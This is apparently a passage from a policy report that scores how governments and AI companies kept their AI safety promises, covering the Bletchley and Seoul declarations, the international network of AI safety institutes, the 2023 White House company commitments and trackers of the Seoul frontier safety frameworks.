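The 29 original signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety and to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue". Ten countries and the EU went further in a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They planned to invest in public testing capability, share test outcomes with other countries where a model will be deployed, and "work towards shared methodologies on testing". They also said they would "look to support" testing capabilities in developing countries.

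The same eleven signed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), in which they support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they express a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They also list possible steps, such as sharing information about models and creating evaluations together, but they introduce the list with "may include", so a coder could not treat any step as a promise.

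The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative set out further plans in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and resolve to work together on future reports about AI risk. They also plan to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit of February 2025, which is the closest the signatories came to giving themselves a deadline. The UK government, as host, described this more firmly in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which says that 27 nations "commit" to work together.

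### Institutes, joint tests and changes of name

*UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023) reported that Britain launched its AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit and that the United States announced one there. According to the Atlantic Council, Japan and Singapore had also established institutes by the Seoul summit, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit.

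The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership was the same in July 2026 as at the founding. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement of intent but are not separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. China and India, which both signed the Bletchley Declaration, are not members.

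Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the network's published joint tests and recorded what each institute did.

| Date | What the institutes tested | Who ran models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks | Singapore, UK, US |
| February 2025 | Two models' safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK |
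| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity | Australia, EU, France, South Korea, Singapore, UK |

The study has 29 records, one for each institute in each test. (The United States did not take part in the third.) Institutes had a documented role in 22 records (76 percent) but ran models in only 13 (45 percent). Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. They translated prompts, checked answers and analysed results, and Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing. These figures may understate what members did, because the first test report names only the three leading institutes. Even so, a scorer who counted any documented role would get a much higher rate than one who required an institute to run models.

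Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025. The network turned to written guidance instead. In February 2026 it published a list of points on which members agreed, and in July it completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Members met in Seoul that month and chose AI agents as their next focus, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some institutes also cooperate in pairs. In October, 30 people from Japan and South Korea attended the first joint technical workshop of the two countries' institutes, according to 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).

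The word "safety" has largely disappeared from the institutes' names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

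The American institute has changed the most. By June 2025 it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary told it to work on security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from its parent agency NIST, says CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

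By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear the move would bring political influence over its findings, while others think it could bring the office prominence and money. Congress may also establish the office in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had backed a bill to do so.

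### The case for counting this as compliance

Most of these promises concern a process. Governments said they would cooperate, and they did. They had to employ people who can test a model before they could share results or compare methods, so founding an institute is a sensible way to start.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave the best-known defence of this patient view, although they were writing about treaties. They argued that states usually intend to keep the agreements they sign, and that when states fall short, the common causes are ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. States also often sign a general agreement first and negotiate specific rules later. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, governments promised little beyond research and sharing information. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol,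 they agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. Anyone who had scored the Vienna Convention as a failure in 1986 because it had not reduced emissions would have misjudged it.

The institutes have some results of this preparatory kind. In the third joint test, members tested whether an AI model can replace human reviewers in judging whether an agent behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model disagreed with the human reviewers about 23 percent of the time and another about 28 percent, and that both were too lenient in most languages. Any institute planning to automate its scoring would need to know this. The full report on the second test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), includes a section of lessons for developers.

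The institutes have also tested models before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both developers had given them early access. This testing is close to what the governments described at Bletchley.

The treaty argument applies only partly to non-binding declarations. Chayes and Chayes relied partly on states' sense that they must obey the law, and a statement of intent creates no equivalent sense of obligation. They also judged whether a level of compliance was acceptable in light of the interests the treaty protects. At Bletchley that interest was the safety of frontier models, so even by that standard, the existence of an institute does not by itself justify a full score.

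### Shallow agreements

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but disputed what others concluded from this. States choose what to sign, and a high compliance rate often means that they agreed to do little more than they would have done without a treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating, so they need more enforcement. A good record on shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a demanding one.

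The Seoul Declaration is shallow in this sense. The leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create institutes, and five of the eleven signatories already had an institute or, in the EU's case, an AI Office. Those five could have kept the promise by keeping these bodies open.

An institute can also operate for years without affecting what a company builds or releases. The statements do not give the institutes power to demand a model or delay its release. In the first joint test and the multilingual part of the second, the institutes used models that anyone could already download. In the third, they hid the models' names and wrote that they were mainly interested in the testing methods, not the results. In the tests on leaks and fraud, the two models behaved safely in only about 57 and 35 percent of cases, even in the language where each did best. Because the names are hidden, outsiders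 cannot check whether either developer fixed the problem.

Still, a shallow promise may be enough for some problems. Institutes that want comparable results all gain from using the same settings, and none gains by secretly using different ones, so this cooperation needs little enforcement. Sharing results for unreleased models is harder. A government may want to protect a domestic company or keep a security flaw secret, and the Bletchley wording lets it do so, since governments promised to share only where this "can be done safely, securely and appropriately". The criticism by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore applies much more to promises to share results than to promises to use the same settings.

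### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and its actual work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt offices, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them to, and that doing so earns them legitimacy whether or not it improves the work. When the structures conflict with daily business, managers keep the two apart and avoid close inspection.

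*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as a government would if it opened a safety institute that tested nothing. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the work has little connection to the goal. For example, an institute could carefully test dozens of models while companies released them exactly as planned. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common, partly because organisations face more pressure to document what they do.

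Activity scoring can miss both forms, although checking whether the promised work took place would catch the first. The Open Government Partnership's separate score for change is meant to catch the second. CAISI is hard to judge because it no longer publishes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is active. It probably still does its job, since it has a role in the American framework for testing models before release. A scorer who asked only whether the United States has an institute would give the country the same mark in 2024 and 2026.

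In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World: The Paradox of Empty Promises* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui looked for decoupling between government promises and conduct by comparing the ratification of human rights treaties with data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. Governments often ratified as window dressing, and repression sometimes became worse afterwards. Yet the growing legitimacy of human rights strengthened civil society groups, whose pressure was associated with better conduct. These findings support both sides in the dispute over AI promises, because a signature was poor evidence of a government's behaviour but may have helped others to change that behaviour later.

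A study of the UN Global Compact is a closer match, because companies join the compact voluntarily and endorse broad principles on matters such as human rights and the environment. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash followed almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of performance and improved only on more superficial ones, so a scorer who counted the superficial improvements would have reported success. The compact did not necessarily make members worse, since firms with something to hide may have been keener to join.

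### Four tests for separating activity from follow-through

A scorer can ask four questions about any institute, meeting or document offered as proof of compliance:

1. Did the signatories promise it?
2. Does it do the task they promised?
3. Did any signatory act differently because of it?
4. Would it have existed anyway?

The network passes the first test because the leaders at Seoul named it as an ambition. The national institutes are a less clear case. At Bletchley governments planned to invest in testing capability, which they could do by setting up an institute but could also have done by paying a university. Nobody promised the Japanese–Korean workshop, so while it is fair evidence that two governments cooperate, it does not make up for a promised item that is missing.

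To apply the second test, a scorer has to compare an institute's current work with the original wording. This comparison matters more after a change of name or mandate. The renamed network still develops testing methods, as the governments at Bletchley said they would. But those governments also wanted frontier models tested before and after release, and the network has not published a joint test of any model for more than a year.

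The third test of compliance requires evidence of a decision. France contributed a cybersecurity benchmark it had built for internal use to the second joint testing exercise. In the third exercise, the British, EU and Australian institutes ran two cybersecurity benchmarks with the same initial settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. These are changes in how the institutes work. Companies matter more for safety, and evidence about them would be a delayed release or a repaired safeguard.

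The fourth test is the hardest, because governments also had domestic reasons to act. The EU needed its AI Office to help enforce the AI Act, which it was negotiating before the Bletchley summit. Under an order described in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the US government now asks companies to show it powerful new models before release. That looks like the testing regime imagined at Bletchley, but it came almost three years later from a different administration, in response to newer models. Its content is also difficult to assess, because the White House had still not released the framework in September, a month after finalising it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

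### Eight promises under three rules

The scores below illustrate the effect of applying these tests to eight promises from the state texts of the two summits. A single coder produced them for this report from public evidence up to 5 December 2026, giving each promise one score for the signatories as a group. The scores are not the findings of any research group, and another coder could reasonably change several of them.

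A promise passes the activity rule if any signatory did something relevant. It passes the delivery rule if the promised item exists or has happened at least once, even if only some signatories took part. It passes the change rule if at least one signatory did something new that earlier plans, domestic policy or another agreement do not explain better. "Unclear" counts as a failure.

| Promise | Summit | Activity | Delivery | Change |
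|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" | Bletchley | Yes | Yes | No |
| "invest in public sector capability for testing" | Bletchley | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| "share the outcomes" of tests with other countries | Bletchley | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| "work towards shared methodologies on testing" | Bletchley | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "look to support" testing capabilities in developing countries | Bletchley | Yes | No | No |
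| "develop an international network" | Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "work together to advance" reports on AI risk | Seoul | Yes | Yes | No |
| develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Seoul | Yes | No | No |
| **Compliance rate** | | **100%** | **75%** | **25%** |

The promise on thresholds best shows the weakness of the activity rule. It passes because institutes did relevant work, measuring dangerous capabilities such as hacking. But the ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, and there is no public sign of a joint proposal by then. The Paris statement contains no thresholds either.

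Whether the promise to developing countries was kept depends on what "testing capabilities" means. Kenya moved from checking Kiswahili answers in the second joint test to writing its own tasks in the third, which is progress. However, the lead institute ran those tasks on its own platform, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya could run or repeat them itself. They also could not tell from the records whether Kenya chose this division of work. A coder who counted the ability to design a test as a testing capability would change the delivery score to "yes" and raise the delivery rate to 88 percent.

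Delivery of the reports on AI risk is easy to confirm. Experts published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February, with the British institute as its secretariat. The change score is "no" because an interim edition had already appeared when the ministers made their promise. The global dialogue also scores "no" on change, because a promise to "sustain" it only requires the governments to continue what they were already doing.

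The two unclear scores are for actions that the Bletchley promises may not have caused. Governments spent money on testing after Bletchley, but Britain and the United States had decided on their institutes by the time the summit ended, and others may have been responding to the same public alarm about AI. The joint tests of Claude and o1 were also new, but Britain and the United States had signed their own agreement on AI safety in April 2024. It's hard to say whether that agreement resulted from the Bletchley promise or replaced it as the cause of the tests. If both scores became "yes", the rate under the change rule would double to 50 percent. Leaving them out of the total would give 33 percent.

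The choice of promises also affects the result. The promises on shared methods and the network both pass the change rule, largely because of the same joint tests. Counting them as one promise would reduce the share of promises that pass from 25 to 14 percent, but the delivery rate would fall only from 75 to 71 percent. Adding more promises to "continue" or "support" existing work would widen the gap between the two rates.

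Signatories could fairly object to the change rule, because they never promised to do anything they would not have done anyway. The delivery rate is therefore the best measure of compliance with these texts, and the change rate is better treated as a rough measure of their effect. Even then, it is lenient here, because both passes were based on how the institutes work with one another, and neither required evidence that a company had built or released a model differently.

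## Company promises to the White House: a rubric built on public disclosure

Outsiders can check whether a government has opened an institute or passed a law, but how an AI company guards its systems is much harder to check, so a scorer usually has to rely on what the company publishes. This problem affects the oldest promises in this field, the eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

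Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score of 53 percent is best read as the share of promises for which companies had published some evidence, which may differ a lot from the share they kept.

### What the companies promised

The commitments cover product safety, security and public trust. For each commitment, the table gives sample wording, the number of indicators (separately scored parts) and the average score.

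| Commitment | Example of the wording | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | "give significant attention to" five kinds of risk | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | "work toward information sharing" | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | "an appropriately secure environment" | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | 2 | 34% |
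| Watermarking and provenance | "develop robust mechanisms" | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | "publicly report model or system capabilities" | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | "support research and development" | 3 | 35% |

Some of the wording is fairly precise. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies promised to give access to weights only to "those whose job function requires it", which an inspector with access to the company could check. But each company can decide for itself what "appropriately secure" means, and it can "work toward" sharing information for years without sharing any.

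The commitments signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, while those signed in September covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. A July signatory that never overtook the rest of the industry could therefore argue that the commitments barely applied to it. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, which fits the September wording better.

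### From eight commitments to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt required, and 0 otherwise. A 0 could mean that the documents fell short or that the researchers found none. With 16 companies, this produced 480 scores.

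The researchers accepted only information that companies had chosen to publish themselves, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and model cards (short documents describing a model). They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They collected the main documents by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more and reviewed what it found.

Two of the four authors scored every indicator independently, each giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and all four authors discussed the rest. This is a better check than anything in the G7 Research Group's manual, but 75.6 percent is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, because two coders who gave out points at random at the final rate of 53 percent would agree about half the time. The authors also refined their criteria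 as disagreements came up, which made the criteria clearer but meant that they wrote some of the rules after seeing the evidence.

The study gives a reason for every score, and these reasons show that the coders did not always apply the criteria evenly. The point for limiting access to model weights required controls specific to weights. Cohere failed because its policy covered "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools", but Google passed with a general statement that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes. OpenAI did not get a point because its report on the o1 model did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively, while Google earned the same point with a short section at the end of a technical report.

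Wang and colleagues describe no stage at which companies could comment on draft scores, whereas the Open Government Partnership gives governments 21 days to do so. A company could improve its score only by publishing more before the cut-off date. The researchers consider this fair because it gives companies control over their scores. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done for an article in MIT Technology Review, and six replied. The replies were brief and she did not score them, but her findings largely agreed with the later study.

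### OpenAI at 83 percent, Apple at 13 percent

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 percent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership earned points on two indicators, but removing both only narrows the gap from about 34 points to 30. The members may have done more to keep their promises, or they may just publish more about their models.

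Model weight security had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent in the abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, but their results table shows 23 percent and ten zeros. The difference comes from Palantir, a software company that, to their knowledge, does not develop frontier models. Palantir has full marks in the table because the promise did not apply to it, but it is counted as a zero in the abstract. Leaving Palantir out seems fairest and gives an average of 18 percent.

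Companies also got full marks by default on watermarking if their main models did not produce sound or images. Eight companies received all four points this way, and Amazon received one because its model did not produce audio. Including Palantir's three points for weight security, promises that did not apply account for 36 of the 256 points in the overall average. Leaving these cases out lowers the average only to 49.5 percent, but it lowers Palantir's score from 47 to 30 percent.

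The overall average also depends on how much each commitment counts. Public reporting has seven indicators and outside reports of flaws have only two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If all eight commitments count equally, the average is 49 percent.

### One vague commitment, from text to score

Wang and colleagues consider the commitment on societal risks the clearest case of vague wording. In its title, the companies promise research on these risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". In the text below it, they "commit generally" to giving power to their trust and safety teams, "advancing AI safety research", improving privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks proactively.

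The researchers turned this into four indicators, one for each of the first four items. Adobe's scores were:

- **Trust and safety teams: 0.** Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence that its trust and safety staff had enough resources and authority.
- **Safety research: 0.** Adobe had done research on AI fairness, which the coders did not count as safety research.
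- **Privacy: 0.** The coders found no evidence.
- **Children: 1.** Adobe used tools that detect known images of child sexual abuse.

Adobe therefore scored 25 percent on this commitment. The decision on safety research is the weakest of the four, because the commitment's title specifically mentions research on bias and discrimination, but none of the four indicators covers it. The coders followed the words "AI safety research", and many researchers do treat fairness as a separate field. However, the source cited for Apple's safety research point is a paper on reducing toxic language, which is not obviously closer to safety than fairness is. Counting Adobe's fairness research would raise its score on this commitment to 50 percent and its overall score from 37 to 40 percent.

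The researchers' reading of the promise on outside reports of flaws is harder to defend. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Either step is enough. But the researchers made each step a separate indicator, so Google, Amazon, Meta and Adobe scored only 50 percent for extending their existing programmes. Inflection set up a new programme and lost a point for not extending an old one, although it had none to extend. If either step counted as full compliance, the average on this commitment would rise from 34 to 50 percent.

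The scores for information sharing depend on counting membership of a group as compliance. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety standards because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the government's standards agency set up. This is reasonable, since they had promised to "establish or join" such a forum. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also earned a point for sharing information with other companies, but the reasons given for their scores do not identify anything they shared. This is activity scoring, although a company that joins such a group has arguably begun to "work toward" sharing.

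Google scored 75 percent on information sharing. The score would fall to 50 percent if the coder required evidence of an actual exchange between companies, and rise to 100 percent if the coder instead counted Google's meetings with governments as work towards sharing.

### When silence counts as failure

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about how they kept their promises. A company could therefore keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them. For example, Apple's technical report describes manual and automatic red-teaming, but the company got no point for internal red-teaming because the report did not name the risks Apple tested for.

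The problem is greatest for model weight security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Excluding Palantir, the coders gave 8 points and 37 zeros on this commitment. Judging by the reasons they gave, they found nothing relevant in about 23 of the 37 cases, and in the rest they found related material that was too general or a promise of future action. They did not cite evidence in any of the 37 cases that a company had left its weights unprotected.

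The published evidence is therefore consistent with almost any actual compliance rate from 18 percent up. Leaving out the 23 cases without evidence would give a rate of 36 percent. The G7 Research Group's manual recommends leaving out such cases in one passage and forbids it in another.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that complete openness about security could undermine it. But they argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made these promises publicly and have said they support transparency. They add that at least one company met each weight security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had an insider threat programme without explaining how it worked.

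This is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but a company may keep its promise and still say little, for reasons such as caution or indifference to its score.

Relying on companies' own documents can also inflate scores. The coders credited companies' claims about their security without independent confirmation. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. For example, Meta earned the child protection point for its partnerships with child safety groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

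The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because the study has no baseline. The automated search was set to look for actions since the beginning of 2023, several months before the first companies signed. Some points rest on even older sources. Salesforce's point for child protection is based on a 2019 document, and Meta's points for climate research and AI education are based on 2022 documents.

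### Three recommendations

The study's first recommendation is that commitments state their goal precisely and specify what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. That precision would have settled whether Adobe's fairness research counted.

The second is to fit commitments to each company or to its role in the AI supply chain. A company that mostly uses other firms' models would not have to make the same promise about weights as one that trains its own. Wang and colleagues point to the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

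The third is that commitments should allow the public to verify them. Companies could, for example, publish a report after six months on what they have done about each promise, including whether they have changed their behaviour. The researchers praise an Anthropic web page that matches the company's actions to its commitments, but note that the page does not prove the company met them.

These recommendations would fix many of the problems in the study's scores. The third matters most, but it would solve only part of the problem. Companies would report what they now leave undisclosed, but someone would still have to check their reports.

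### Testing disclosure: the Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 has already tried something close to the third recommendation. In 2023 it published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions on subjects such as risk management, security and transparency. The following year it asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code.

OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the result as an online questionnaire based on the 11 actions. Organisations report on their risk assessments and on how they manage risk, report incidents and share information. The standard questions are meant to make their answers comparable.

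This would have made the White House study easier. The sixth action in the code concerns the security of model weights, so the coders could have compared companies' answers on that subject instead of searching hundreds of documents. A company that left the question blank would also have been more conspicuous than one that never published a page on the subject.

The OECD lists 17 organisations that helped to design the framework, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The list is not a record of who has reported, so a scorer who used it as one could overstate participation by counting companies that helped with the questionnaire but have not answered it.

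The OECD says the framework lets organisations "demonstrate their alignment" with the code, but describes no step for checking their answers. Companies could use the questionnaire to report good practice in all 23 cases where the White House study found nothing on weight security. If coders accepted those answers, the rate would rise from 18 to 69 percent, even if no company had changed its security. Some of that rise might reflect good practices that companies had not previously disclosed, but outsiders could not tell how much.

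Structured reporting works best as a first step. It gives an auditor specific claims to test, and a company that lies in a formal report takes a greater risk than one that says nothing. But reporting is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can decline to report.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that President Trump published a text signed by the same six companies that day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same document.

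The new text is shorter and focuses on how companies control their most advanced models. The table compares it with the 2023 commitments on the features that matter most for scoring, using Duball's account for 2026.

| Feature | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | None | None mentioned |
| Reporting | Public reports on new models | Internal progress reports, reviewed by a board committee |
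| Checks | No system for monitoring compliance | Independent audits and an independent board-level committee |
| Enforcement | None | None announced |

The audits are the main improvement because an auditor with access to a company could see whether it restricts access to its model weights, which the people who scored the 2023 promises could not. A board committee is a weaker check because it belongs to the company, but it could still find problems that managers would prefer to ignore.

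The wording is still loose. Companies are to have "robust internal controls", and "robust" also appears in the 2023 promises on watermarking and insider threats. Companies are also to give oversight staff enough power to "ensure models do not hack" technical systems. One scorer could treat any hack by a model as a breach, while another could decide that the company kept its promise as long as the staff had enough authority, even if a hack happened. The second reading resembles the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams, on which only Google and Inflection earned a point.

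Duball mentions no duty to publish the audits or the progress reports. If companies keep both private, the Joint Commitment could improve their conduct while leaving outsiders with no more evidence than before. A company that passed a strict audit but did not disclose it would score zero under the White House study's rules.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the agreement he sponsored relies on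 independent audits.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment a start, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection would still apply even if all six companies kept their promises.

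To be scored fairly, the companies would need to publish at least the auditor's name, the date and scope of the audit, and a summary of the findings, though they could leave out details that would help an attacker. A scorer should also accept evidence from outside the companies. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Such a report is directly relevant to whether a company's internal controls work, but the White House study's rules would exclude it because OpenAI did not publish the emails itself.

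## One promise, several trackers: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework would explain how the company will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Because the promise specifies a document and a deadline, it should be one of the easiest AI commitments to score. Yet trackers disagree about how many companies kept it, with estimates ranging from 38 to 63 percent. The best framework scores only 34 percent on a scale adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

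### What a scorer can check

The text of the commitments is available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table separates what an outsider can check from what the companies left to their own judgment.

| Part of the promise | What an outsider can check | What the companies left open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Whether a framework was public by the Paris summit | How detailed it must be |
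| Thresholds | Whether the company sets them, explains its choice and gives examples | Which risks are "intolerable" |
| Safeguards | Whether the company says how it will choose them | How strong they must be |
| Crossing a threshold | Whether there is an explicit process | When safeguards "cannot be applied" |
| Accountability | Whether the company has assigned roles | What resources are "sufficient" |
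| Outside involvement | Whether the company explains it | Whether there is any ("if at all") |
| Later changes | Whether the company publishes its reasons | How far it may weaken the framework |

The companies also agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A framework whose thresholds nobody can measure therefore falls short of the Seoul text itself, although "should" is weaker than "will".

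The strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so outsiders can rarely show a breach unless the company publishes the evidence.

The signatories also affirmed eight "best practices", such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. These match almost item by item the eight White House commitments of 2023, which nine of the sixteen companies had already signed. The trackers have focused mostly on the frameworks, which were the new part.

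### What each tracker counts

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets the lowest threshold. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts any company that has published a policy, and twelve have. METR has an interest in such policies, having introduced the idea in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, also welcomed the commitments in the British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Still, a list of published documents leaves little room for bias.

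The rate is 63 percent for the original signatories (ten of sixteen) or 60 percent for all signatories (twelve of twenty). Dividing twelve by sixteen gives 75 percent, which is wrong because two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four companies that joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

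The original signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). On signing day, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris. All sixteen original signatories undertook to publish a framework, and the text has no exception for companies that fall behind. That weakens the argument a missing company might make, that the commitments cover only frontier models and it doesn't build any.

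The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against corner-cutting by AI companies, set a higher threshold. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker records whether each company fulfilled every component of the promise. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the tracker showed after the deadline that six companies had met the commitments fully, four had met them partly and six had fallen short. Counting only full compliance gives a rate of 38 percent. Counting partial compliance as half raises the rate to 50 percent, and counting it as full raises it to 63 percent, the same as METR's rate for the original signatories.

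Midas also gave letter grades, and the highest was Anthropic's B−. A company could therefore fulfil every component and still get a mediocre grade, probably because Midas found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. A reader who sees only the grades could think a company had broken its promise when its framework was merely weak.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, examined the frameworks in much more detail. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A criterion gets 0 percent if the company doesn't mention it and 25 percent if the company partially addresses it, and firm promises score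 higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best framework on each criterion would score 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from high-risk industries and call them an aspirational benchmark. Anthropic's score therefore doesn't mean that it kept a third of its Seoul promise, because no company promised to meet the standards of industries such as nuclear power.

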